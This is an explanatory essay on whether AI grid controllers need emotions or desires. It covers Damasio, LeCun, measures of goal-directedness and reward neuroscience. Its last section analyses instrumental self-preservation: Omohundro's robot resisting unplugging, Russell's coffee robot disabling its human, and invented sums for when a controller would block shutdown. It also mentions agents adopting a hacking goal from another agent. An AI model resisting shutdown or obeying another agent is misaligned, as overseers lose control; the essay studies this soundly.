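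One of Antonio Damasio's patients, who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for an appointment. When Damasio finally suggested one, the patient accepted it at once. On another occasion, the same man drove calmly over an icy road where other drivers panicked, braked and skidded. The lack of emotional reaction that hindered him in choosing a date helped him on the ice, and a control room during a fault is more like the icy road.

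Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced the Iowa gambling task in 1994 to study such patients. A player receives $2,000 in play money and picks cards one at a time from four decks, without knowing that the game will end after 100 cards. Each card in decks A and B pays $100, but penalties total $1,250 for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. Each card in decks C and D pays $50, and penalties total $250 for every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing mostly from A and B.

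The same group then asked whether the body reacts before the player understands the game. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), they measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, in ten healthy players and six patients, and stopped the game at intervals to ask what the players knew. By about the tenth card, the healthy players had begun to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad deck. They reported a hunch at around card 50, and by about card 80 seven of the ten could explain how the decks differed. The patients never developed the anticipatory sweating. Three patients correctly described the bad decks but still chose from them.

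Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) challenged the claim that the healthy players had chosen well before they knew why. They repeated the task but asked players more detailed questions and had them rate each deck numerically. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough about the decks to explain their choices, and their reports identified the better strategy more reliably than their behaviour did. The sweating might therefore have accompanied conscious knowledge without separately influencing the choice.

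The patients may instead have failed because they had trouble reversing an early preference. The bad decks look better at first because their large penalties come later. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) reordered the cards to remove that early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage performed normally. Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence (2006) reviewed the hypothesis and concluded that it needed more support, partly because there was little evidence that signals from the body cause good choices. Helen Steingroever and colleagues (2013) found that healthy players often prefer decks with infrequent losses, including deck B, one of the bad ones. A poor score is therefore an unreliable sign that someone lacks emotional guidance.

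Even if Damasio is right about people, a program can play this game without bodily signals. It could keep an estimate Q of each deck's value and correct it after every card:

Q ← Q + α(x − Q)

Here x is the money won or lost on the card, and α, a small fraction, sets how much each card changes the estimate. Over many cards, the estimates for A and B would settle near −$25 and those for C and D near +$25. The program would overrate deck B at first, because only one card in ten carries a penalty and the others pay $100. It would have to see that penalty before it could lower its estimate, but it would not need a bodily reaction to do so.

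### LeCun's cost module and critic

LeCun, who had argued alongside Zador that robots need no survival instinct, later proposed a design in which valuations of this kind drive everything an agent does. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent whose world model predicts how its surroundings would change if it took a given series of actions. A cost module then assigns each predicted state a single number, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes as the agent's level of discomfort.

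The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures what is wrong at the moment, such as damage to a robot or a broken constraint. The critic is trainable and predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later. In a simple version, the agent looks H steps ahead and searches for the actions that minimise

F = I(s₁) + I(s₂) + … + I(s_H) + T(s_H)

where I is the intrinsic cost of each predicted state and T is the critic's estimate of the costs that come after the last one. For a grid, I could measure overloaded lines and unserved demand, and a simulator of power flows could serve as the world model.

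LeCun compares pain, pleasure and hunger to the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation to the critic's predictions. He concludes that the presence of the cost module suggests agents of this type "will inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". The claim is only about an equivalent of emotions, in agents built to his design, and it follows almost directly from his decision to call the output of these two parts emotion. By the same standard, the dispatch program's £6,000 penalty for each megawatt-hour of unserved demand would be an equivalent of pain.

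The contents of the intrinsic cost matter more than its name. LeCun's example terms for a robot include low energy reserves, dangerous temperatures, curiosity and pleasure in human company. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that LeCun's paper never specifies how to compute these terms. He argues that an agent built to avoid hunger or pain could have reason to resist human control, and that the suggested social drives would not reliably make it kind. He thinks removing hunger and pain would not be enough, because many other aims create similar incentives. But a grid controller's designers can at least leave out terms for hunger and pain.

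### The same work on a grid

An under-frequency relay meets both of Simon's requirements for an interrupt. It measures the frequency continuously, and if the frequency falls below a set limit, it disconnects a block of customers, whatever the dispatch software is doing. In Britain the first limit is 48.8 hertz. On 9 August 2019 the frequency fell to that limit after lightning struck a transmission line and two large power stations lost output. Relays disconnected about a million customers, and the frequency returned to normal within about five minutes.

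Every relay has its own electronics, so relays can monitor the frequency while the controller plans the next hour. To that extent, a grid controller avoids the limit Simon's argument starts from, which is that a mind can attend to only a few things at once. But its planning still has to be interrupted sometimes. If a relay disconnects a city while a program is calculating dispatch, the program has to discard its work because the demand it was planning for has gone. Simon also pointed out that parallel parts that depend heavily on one another need a coordinator, and that the coordinator works serially.

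An interrupt responds only to the conditions it monitors. During the Iberian blackout, load shedding waited for low frequency while the voltage was rising. An experienced engineer might feel uneasy about a reading that no rule mentions, and this generality is perhaps the best practical argument for something like emotion. An anomaly detector can supply part of it by comparing each measurement with a forecast:

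z = |y − ŷ| / σ

Here y is the measurement, ŷ is the forecast and σ is the usual size of the error. If the forecast voltage is 400 kilovolts, the usual error is 2 and the measured voltage is 408, then z is 4, and the controller could stop routine optimisation without knowing the cause. The threshold is hard to set because a low one would interrupt useful work all day, while a high one may make the controller respond too late. Simon described a human version of the first problem, in which intense stimuli keep interrupting a person and prevent any organised response.

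Operators already follow a rule that serves the same purpose as caution. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that transmission operators generally follow the N-1 standard, which requires the grid to stay secure if any single component fails. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 500 MW, connect plant A from the earlier dispatch example. At full output, A sends 300 MW down each line. If one line fails, the other must carry all 600 MW, overloading it by 20%. The rule therefore limits A to 500 MW, and the more expensive plant B supplies the other 100 MW, which raises the cost of the hour from £38,000 to £41,000.

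That £3,000 buys protection against an event that will probably not happen in the next hour. An anxious operator might pay it too, but her anxiety might grow after a frightening week or fade after a quiet year, whereas the rule stays the same until someone changes it. The basic version of the rule covers only one failure at a time, so it leaves out some dangers that might worry her, such as the Iberian cascade, which consisted of many failures.

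A critic can anticipate trouble before any limit is reached. Van der Sar and colleagues give the basic learning rule, which for costs instead of rewards is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [c + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the predicted future cost from state s, c is the cost just incurred, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 10 for a hot afternoon with one line at 85% of its limit. Five minutes later nothing has failed, but the grid has entered a state with a predicted cost of 40. If γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1, the prediction for the hot afternoon rises to 10 + 0.1 × (39.6 − 10), or about 13. After many such afternoons the controller would act earlier.

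LeCun would call a prediction of harm the equivalent of fear, and at least one successful grid agent has had this in some form. The winner of the spring 2020 L2RPN competition used an actor-critic method, in which a critic helps train the network that chooses the actions. After training, such a network can generally work without its critic, so the agent can act cautiously even when nothing in it predicts harm.

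The 2021 L2RPN competition added a form of distress call, an alarm that an agent could raise when it needed a human operator's help. If the grid failed, the agent's alarm score was positive if it had raised a timely alarm and negative if it had not. The organisers divided the grid into three areas and gave more credit for an alarm that identified the correct one. They also gave each agent an attention budget, so it could not protect its score by raising alarms constantly.

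The winning agents predicted their own failures in different ways. The first-placed agent had a separate module that raised the alarm when neither topology changes nor its emergency measures could clear an overload. The second-placed agent combined rules with a neural network. The third used tree search, whose simulations could also show early that a failure was coming. A worried person calls for help for much the same reason, because she expects her own efforts to fail, but the agents made that prediction by simulation and classification.

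### Curiosity as a calculation

The most general reply to the argument for emotion is *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book and both work on the risks of advanced AI, accept that a capable agent has to investigate things it doesn't understand. But they argue that it doesn't have to do this the human way, in which a question produces desire and the answer produces pleasure. It could instead estimate the value of information, meaning how much better its decisions would be if it knew more.

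Wind cools a power line and so raises the amount it can safely carry. Suppose plant A has a single line, which is equally likely to have a safe limit today of 500 MW or 600 MW. Without a measurement the controller must assume 500 MW, and the hour costs £41,000. With one, it has an even chance of being able to use the cheaper plan:

value of measuring = 41,000 − (½ × 38,000 + ½ × 41,000) = £1,500

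A controller that minimised cost would take the measurement if it cost less than £1,500. It would stop seeking the answer once the answer could no longer change its plan, even if a human engineer was still curious.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent could learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, and then check them routinely. This is their answer to the objection that some discoveries have a value nobody can estimate in advance, as when a person pokes at an odd patch of earth for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. They argue that a calculation of when to try new options and when to settle on the best one found so far could likewise replace boredom, which keeps people from doing one thing forever.

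Their answer is most plausible for the superintelligent system they have in mind, which could learn such patterns quickly. A weaker system may be unable to do the calculation, so a crude built-in preference for novelty could be more practical. Byrnes thinks curiosity may be essential for LeCun's kind of agent to work at all. But that agent has to learn how the world works largely for itself, while a grid controller can start with a simulator and the known physics of power flow. It can also explore in the simulator rather than on the live grid, where opening a line to see what happens could cut power to a city.

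Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the chess program Stockfish plays better than any human without being happy or sad, and that a chess player doesn't need to be attached to its pawns to protect them when that helps it win. But they allow that other AIs, such as language models, might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, they answer "Probably not", but also warn against the opposite mistake of expecting a machine to be rigid or unimaginative.

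### A dispute about words and a dispute about behaviour

Much of the disagreement is about what to call these mechanisms. Simon's list of ways a program can decide to stop included "impatience", which meant stopping after a set time, perhaps with the best answer so far, and "discouragement", which meant stopping after a set of methods had failed. Commercial optimisation software often has a time limit too, but its users don't usually call it impatient. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes robots with battery sensors that move less as their power runs down, and calls this behaviour "anxiety-like". A program that runs a grid battery also discharges it less readily when little energy remains and a shortage is likely, because the value of the remaining energy rises.

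If any state that interrupts or assigns value counts as an emotion, a grid controller needs emotions, and its under-frequency relays already have them, but none of these mechanisms qualifies if an emotion must include bodily change or feeling. The choice of definition would not change the orders the controller gives. Both sides can use the term "functional emotion" to describe the mechanism without deciding whether it involves feeling.

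For highly autonomous general systems, Li and colleagues favour a form of artificial emotion, meaning a controlled internal drive and a way of assigning value. They think emotional components are unnecessary for narrow tasks and may reduce efficiency. We can also learn little about grids from the improvements they report. One memory system with an emotional component raised accuracy from 46.1% to 51.1% on a benchmark that tested recognition of human emotions. In a robot assembly task, people preferred an expressive robot that apologised, although it took significantly longer than a neutral one.

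The substantive dispute is whether these mechanisms bring other features of emotion with them. In people, an emotion often outlasts its cause and affects unrelated decisions. Jennifer Lerner, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein (2004) found that participants who had watched a disgusting film clip asked less for an ordinary object they owned than participants who had watched a neutral one, even though the object had nothing to do with the films. A controller that worked this way might buy too much reserve in the north because of unrelated problems in the south that morning.

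To test for mood, engineers could run two copies of a controller through different simulated weeks, one quiet and one with a near-collapse, and then put both in the same situation. A policy that depends only on the current state must give the same orders, or the same probabilities of orders, in both cases, but a controller that has a memory or continues to learn might not. Both copies would need the same relevant facts, because a week of faults can be a good reason for caution. For example, extra reserve is sensible if a line failed in a storm that is still blowing. It would be closer to mood if one copy still held more reserve long after the storm, even though both knew the same facts.

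To test for spillover, engineers could make one task harder and check whether decisions in an unrelated task change. They could also look inside the network for a signal that rises during emergencies, then raise it artificially on a calm day. If dispatch, maintenance planning and the wording of messages to staff all changed together, the signal would resemble an emotion much more than a relay does. Researchers have already intervened in this way on emotion representations in the language model Claude. Engineers can restrict how such a signal spreads in a controller built from separate programs, but in one large network that does every task, they would have to test for it.

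Neither test would detect feeling. A controller could carry the effects of a bad week into the next without anything being unpleasant for it. Sloman held that feeling an emotion requires self-monitoring in addition to the mechanisms that produce the emotional state, and that the full human range of emotions would also require a body or a simulation of one. Engineers could look for self-monitoring in a controller's design. Finding none would be evidence against feeling on Sloman's account, though someone with a different theory might not accept it. If they found some, they would still have to ask whether it involved any experience, since software can record its own errors and processing load for practical reasons.

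## Having a goal without having a feeling

A goal, as defined so far, is the outcome that a system's choices steer towards. That is enough for everyday purposes, but it doesn't explain what counts as a choice, or why a governor might have a goal when a river running to the sea does not. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed more exact tests, based on whether describing a system as having goals helps to predict its behaviour, whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects, or how strongly its behaviour points towards a particular goal. None of these tests requires feeling, so a system could pass them all without feeling anything.

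### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. He held that we are justified in attributing such states to anything whose behaviour they help us predict. An engineer could trace the code of the dispatch program that had to supply 800 MW from two plants to predict its orders. It is quicker to assume that the program wants the lowest cost and believes the line from the cheaper plant can carry 500 MW, and to conclude that it will order 500 MW from that plant and 300 MW from the other. The same assumption saves little work with a governor, because one short formula predicts everything it does.

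An old objection is that software has no goals and only its human operator does. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, replies that it is increasingly useful to predict what AI agents will do by treating them as having goals and beliefs, an approach called the intentional stance. It cites the July 2026 attack on the website Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal, hacking the site, that came from another AI agent and not from a person. It says that mathematicians still need precise definitions of "goal" and "belief".

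*A Matter of Time* (2026) defends a version of the objection by contrasting a machine, whose designer gives it a goal, with a living organisation, which generates its own most basic goal of continuing to exist. On this account, the goal of balancing the grid would belong to the controller's designers. But the controller would issue the same orders whoever owned the goal, and even this stricter account doesn't require conscious intention.

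### What happens when a valve works backwards

A system can behave as if it had a goal just by chance, so being able to predict its behavior by assuming a goal doesn't show that it has one. For example, a rock of the right size blocks a pipe as well as if it were trying to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. This excludes the rock, which would do the same thing if the pipe were too wide for it to block.

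Their main example is a mouse on ice, which has to choose between left and right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips to the opposite side three times out of four. Going left then gives the 0.70 chance. A mouse that has learned about the change and is after the cheese will set off to the left, away from where the cheese probably is.

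An engineer could run the same experiment on a power station by reversing a valve, so that an order to open it closes it. Suppose the valve feeds a 600 MW turbine that is producing 400 MW when the frequency drops by 0.1 hertz. The droop governor orders enough steam for another 24 MW, but output falls by 24 MW instead. The frequency drops further, so the governor keeps ordering the valve to open wider until the valve is shut. The governor has followed its formula throughout, but it only measures the gap in frequency and has no model of what its orders do.

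A planner does have a goal, such as producing 424 MW. Let v be the fraction by which it orders the valve to open. Normally the output is 600v MW, so the planner orders v = 0.71. If the valve's control is reversed, so that an order to open the valve closes it, and engineers enter this change in the planner's model, the predicted output becomes 600(1 − v) and the same search gives v = 0.29. The planner now orders the valve mostly shut because its model predicts that this will open it. If nobody updates the model, the planner keeps ordering 0.71 and gets roughly 175 MW. A planner that compared its predictions with the measured output could detect the reversal itself.

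A learned agent with fixed weights will usually fail as the governor does, however well it performed in training. Retraining it in a simulator with the reversed valve changes its behaviour by trial and error. Suppose a simple learner values "open" at +1 and "close" at −1 when the frequency is low, and moves each value a tenth of the way towards the latest result. After the reversal, opening scores −1 and closing scores +1. Once the learner has tried each order seven times, "open" has fallen to about −0.04 and "close" has risen to about +0.04, so it chooses to close. A network with a memory might adapt without retraining if it had trained on both normal and reversed valves, because it could have learned to test a valve with a small order and act on the result.

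Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. They count the existing thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the alteration. Likewise, they count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

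The controllers' responses to the reversed valve therefore differ in degree. The planner adapts in one calculation once it has the information, the learner needs repeated trials, and the governor needs a person to rewire it. Controllers also differ in the range of changes they can handle. A planner can adjust to a new fuel price or line limit if its model includes them, but a planner whose model covers only line flows cannot account for the rising voltage that brought down the Iberian grid. Feeling alarm would not help the governor with its valve either, because it needs information about the effect of its commands.

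A related test shows whether a system values something as an end or only as a means. If experimenters made the mouse's chance of getting the cheese independent of where it stood, the mouse would have no reason to care how slippery the ice was. This would show that its position had mattered only as a way to get the cheese. Engineers could similarly tell a controller that a line's failure would no longer affect any customer. If the controller then stopped protecting the line, it had valued the line only as a means.

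### Scores for goal-directedness

The verdict of Kenton and colleagues' method depends on how someone models the system. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that it finds an agent in one model of the mouse but not in another that has essentially the same causal structure and labels its variables differently. Their alternative turns Dennett's idea into a score. They predict a system's behaviour once on the assumption that it pursues a given goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, and once on the assumption that it chooses at random. The score is the improvement in prediction. For a choice between two options, with probability p of taking the better one, it is

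score = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A controller that chose the better of two orders 95% of the time would score 0.49.

On this measure, a governor that could only choose between more steam and less would score 0.69 with a normal valve, where it always chooses correctly, and the same with a reversed valve, where it always chooses wrongly. The scores match because behaviour that consistently works against a goal is no more likely to be an accident than behaviour that consistently serves it. MacDermott and colleagues say that a minus sign could mark such cases. The normal governor would still get the maximum score, though, even though it doesn't meet Kenton and colleagues' definition because it doesn't adapt. MacDermott and colleagues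 acknowledge that their score covers only the conditions under which the system runs, and suggest that measuring the system after deliberate changes might correct this.

Success at an easy task is also weaker evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid of squares with a cliff along one edge, where an agent earned a reward for reaching a goal region. When they enlarged the region from one square to three, an optimal agent's goal-directedness score fell from 37.8 to 16.8. By the same reasoning, a week of stable frequency in mild weather is weak evidence of what a controller is aiming for.

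In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after that piece, any piece, or relief from hunger, and its run is consistent with all three goals. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The same problem would arise for a grid controller, because the goals of holding 50 hertz, staying within legal limits and avoiding fines would usually lead to the same orders. It is much less serious for a dispatch program than for a learned network, because engineers can read the program's objective.

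Ability complicates the picture further, since a system can fail because it is weak or because it doesn't use the strength it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the ratio

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the system's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from random choices, and R* is the score it could reach if it used its abilities fully. If random choices earn 20 points, full use of its abilities would earn 70 and the system earns 60, then GD is 0.8.

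Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in the spring of 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. Its measurements of the blocks were imprecise, but it could take as many as it liked. Models that estimated heights well when that was the whole task often took too few measurements when they also had to build the tower. Most models scored below 1, meaning they didn't fully use their abilities, and prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. Those models are now well out of date, but the method still applies. Everitt and colleagues describe how "motivated" the models are, but they calculate this only from task scores.

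*Defining AI Agents* (2026) instead describes a scale based on how well a system represents and keeps a goal. A system at the lowest level only reacts and has no representation of a goal. At the next level, it can restate a goal but is easily redirected. Higher levels require it to keep the goal for longer. The governor, which earned full marks for consistency, would be at the bottom of this scale.

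Researchers have to examine a system's internals to look for a represented goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through small mazes. They could decode a rough map of its own position and the goal's from its internal activity, and its moves broadly agreed with that map. In some mazes they included a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it, which suggests that the key strongly influenced its moves despite being useless for the task.

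### Wanting without liking

Animals can also pursue things they don't enjoy. Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that animals worked for rewards because the rewards gave them pleasure, and that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, produced the pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) recalls believing this too until his own experiments on rats changed his mind.

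Testing the idea required a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on the animal's effort. The amount a rat eats is a poor measure because the rat must first approach the food. As *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains, experimenters instead put a taste directly into the animal's mouth and record its facial reactions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste bitter quinine.

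Berridge and Terry Robinson (1998) destroyed rats' dopamine neurons with a toxin. Some rats lost as much as 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. Rats with such damage starve beside food unless someone feeds them by tube. But the rats in the study still made normal facial reactions to sugar and quinine, so they had apparently lost the motivation to eat without losing the pleasure.

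Susana Peciña and colleagues (2003) found the reverse in mice with a mutation that raised the level of dopamine between neurons by about 70%. When the mice ran down a corridor for a sweet reward, they set off sooner, paused less often and learned the task in fewer trials than ordinary mice. But they showed no stronger signs of pleasure than ordinary mice when they tasted sugar.

In a later experiment, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of intensely salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt in their new state. They could not have been remembering a pleasant taste, because the taste had always been unpleasant.

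Evidence from addiction also suggests that dopamine is not pleasure. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more responsive. If dopamine were pleasure, people with an addiction should then enjoy the drug more and perhaps need less of it, but *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* remarks that nobody thinks this describes addiction.

Berridge's group writes "wanting" in quotation marks to mean an urge triggered by rewards and their cues. According to *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, this urge can be unconscious and need not be pleasant. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes it from ordinary wanting, in which a person has a definite aim in mind. The experiments therefore separate one kind of motivation from pleasure, but not from all feeling, since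 a rat may feel something like craving as it approaches the lever.

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, connects goals and feelings more closely. In his theory, genes specify certain rewards as goals, and the same specification makes an animal work for a reward and produces an emotion when it gets the reward or fails to. He argues that this is efficient for evolution. But his argument is about how genes build animals, and even if he is right, an engineer who writes an objective function doesn't have to add an emotional state that follows success.

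### A worm that acts and Weather Watchers that cannot

In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri argues that motivated action doesn't require a feeling of motivation. His example is *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons. When hungry, it is more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food, just as a hungry person is more willing to go out in the cold. Suri allows that the worm may have some faint experience, but doubts it has the rich feeling people call motivation. He suggests that in humans one neural process produces both the action and the feeling, which makes the feeling seem to cause the action when it doesn't. A machine could then select an action and pursue it with suitable intensity without any such feeling.

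The worm's behaviour can also be read as a sign that it feels something. *What if worms were sentient?* (2023) notes that scientists generally take this kind of flexible behaviour, in which an animal trades one need against another, as evidence of sentience. Orenstein (2021), in *Feast or forage?*, reports that neuroscientists at MIT traced the circuit that governs the worm's foraging decisions, but knowing the circuit doesn't tell us whether a hungry worm feels anything.

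Trade-offs are weaker evidence of feeling in a machine than in an animal. A dispatch program weighs the cost of fuel against the penalty for unserved demand, and its designers can point to the line of arithmetic that does this. The program supports Suri's claim about machines better than the worm does, because nobody has to guess what else is happening inside it.

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the opposite case, the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they cannot act. One might hope for sun all morning and be disappointed by cloud. If such creatures are possible, desire can't simply be a disposition to act.

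The philosophers Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker define desire this way, and according to the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) they seem to have found the Weather Watchers a particularly troublesome counterexample. A natural reply is that a Weather Watcher who wants sun would make it sunny if it could. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, considers this reply too easy. If the conditions for a disposition are that broad, anyone who wants anything has one, and the definition no longer tells us much about desire.

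The Weather Watchers show at most that a creature could desire without acting. They give no reason to think that a grid controller could act on a goal without desiring anything. The governor and the planner are better evidence for that. Strawson would deny that such a controller had desires, because he ties wanting to the experience of pleasure and displeasure. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson that a disposition to act is not the core of wanting, but finds hardly any argument for tying it to pleasure.

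### If desire requires pleasure or reward

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argued that desire has three aspects: motivation, pleasure and reward. He considered reward essential and the other two its usual effects. On his account, to want something is for one's brain to treat it as a reward, meaning that getting it drives a particular kind of learning, which in mammals depends on dopamine. A depressed person could therefore still want her team to win, even if she did nothing about it and would take little pleasure in a win.

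One objection is that learning seems to be the wrong test of whether someone wants something. Suppose a woman suddenly loses the ability to learn from rewards. She still goes to the kitchen for water, enjoys drinking it and is annoyed when the tap is dry. It is hard to believe that she no longer wants water. Noa Latham (2006) responded to Schroeder that theories of desire based on motivation, pleasure and reward need not be rivals.

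The theories disagree about which controllers have desires.

| What desire requires | Dispatch program | Agent during reward training |
|---|---|---|
| A disposition to act | Has desires, if issuing orders counts as acting | Has desires, on the same condition |
| Pleasure or displeasure | Has none, unless it feels something | Has none, unless it feels something |
| Learning driven by reward | Has none, because it does not learn | May have desires |

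Even if the strictest theory of desire is right and the dispatch program has no true desires, it will still order as much power from the cheaper plant as the line allows and the rest from the other plant. Anyone who knows its objective, its constraints and its model of the grid can predict this without deciding whether it wants anything. The theory would matter for other questions, such as whether overriding the program frustrates a desire.

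A learned controller is harder to predict because the trained network may follow a pattern other than the one engineers meant to reward, if that pattern earned the same reward in training. The difference may not affect the controller's orders until conditions change. This problem can arise whether or not the controller has desires. One way to test for it is to reverse a valve in the simulator and see what orders the controller gives.

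## How self-protection could arise without any emotion

A controller that feels nothing still picks the orders that score best on its objective. If that objective adds up rewards over months or years, switching the controller off ends them, so an order that prevents the shutdown can score well. Staying switched on could therefore be an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. This could happen with almost any machine that has a long task, which is the main objection to treating a controller without human motives as harmless.

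### From playing chess to guarding the off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. He explained the reasoning in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot has a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, which counts games won against good opponents. If the roboticist unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so a robot that compares the expected scores of its options will prefer those that keep it plugged in. If it predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it can get a higher expected score by killing him, because the formula includes no penalty for murder.

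By the same reasoning, the robot would try to get more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. It would also resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Some critics said the argument applied only to evolved systems, or only to emotional ones. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he replied that it applies to anything that tries to accomplish something, including committees, companies and insect hives. A company, for example, keeps cash in reserve against bankruptcy, though only its staff can fear it. He allowed for a few odd exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

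Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to file them. Similarly, a grid controller could protect itself as a step in a plan without feeling any urge to do so.

Nick Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. Self-preservation is one such aim if the agent's goal extends into the future and the agent could help achieve it by continuing to exist. Its designers need not have made it value survival for its own sake.

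Bostrom adds that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular machine, but it still has reason to protect its goal. If a grid controller had an exact duplicate in a second control centre, losing one server would barely affect its pursuit of that goal. But if an engineer changed the objective in both copies, neither would pursue the original goal any longer. Omohundro thinks copies would still usually protect themselves, because each would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others', though that reason seems weak for exact duplicates.

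### Russell's coffee robot

In 2019, Zador and LeCun argued in Scientific American that AI needs no survival instinct. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the public argument that followed on Facebook among several well-known AI researchers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened with a small Markov decision process in which a robot earns reward only by fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the best policy for fetching the coffee must include pressing the button.

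Suppose the robot's reward for fetching the coffee is 1, and there is a 1% chance that the human will switch it off on the way. Leaving the human alone then has an expected reward of 0.99, while pressing the button has a reward of 1. The robot would still press the button if the chance were one in a million, because pressing it carries no penalty and the reward gives no value to the human. Russell stressed that he had not put in any hatred, desire for power, emotions or survival instinct.

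### A grid version with invented numbers

Unlike the coffee robot's task, a grid controller's task goes on indefinitely, so we have to add up its rewards over time. The numbers here are invented. The controller earns a reward of 1 for each day it runs the grid, starting today. Each night there is a 1% chance that engineers will shut it down permanently. The controller can permanently block shutdown by accepting a one-time penalty c, measured in days of reward. The discount factor γ applies once per day.

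If the controller blocks shutdown, it earns 1 every day. Before the cost of blocking, this is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

which is 100 when γ is 0.99. If it does not block, the chance that it is still running after t nights is 0.99ᵗ, so the value is

1 + 0.99γ + (0.99γ)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99γ)

With γ at 0.99, this comes to 1 / (1 − 0.9801), or 50.25. The difference is 49.75, so the controller blocks whenever c is below that. It would give up nearly 50 days of reward to remove a 1% nightly risk.

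With γ at 0.5, blocking is worth 2 and not blocking is worth 1 / (1 − 0.495), or 1.98. The controller blocks only if c is below 0.02, which is the reward for about half an hour. With γ at 0, only today's reward counts, so both choices are worth 1 and the controller never gives up any reward to block.

The result also depends on what the reward counts. Suppose it counts days on which the lights stay on under any operator, and a backup system does the job 95% as well as the controller. The daily reward is then at least 0.95, which is worth 95 in total when γ is 0.99. The controller adds 0.05 on each day that it runs, worth 0.05 × 50.25, or 2.51. Not blocking is therefore worth 97.51, and the threshold falls to 2.49. If the backup is as good as the controller, both choices are worth 100 and blocking has no benefit.

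| What the reward counts | γ | Value without blocking | Value with blocking, before cost | Controller blocks if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days the controller runs | 0.99 | 50.25 | 100 | 49.75 |
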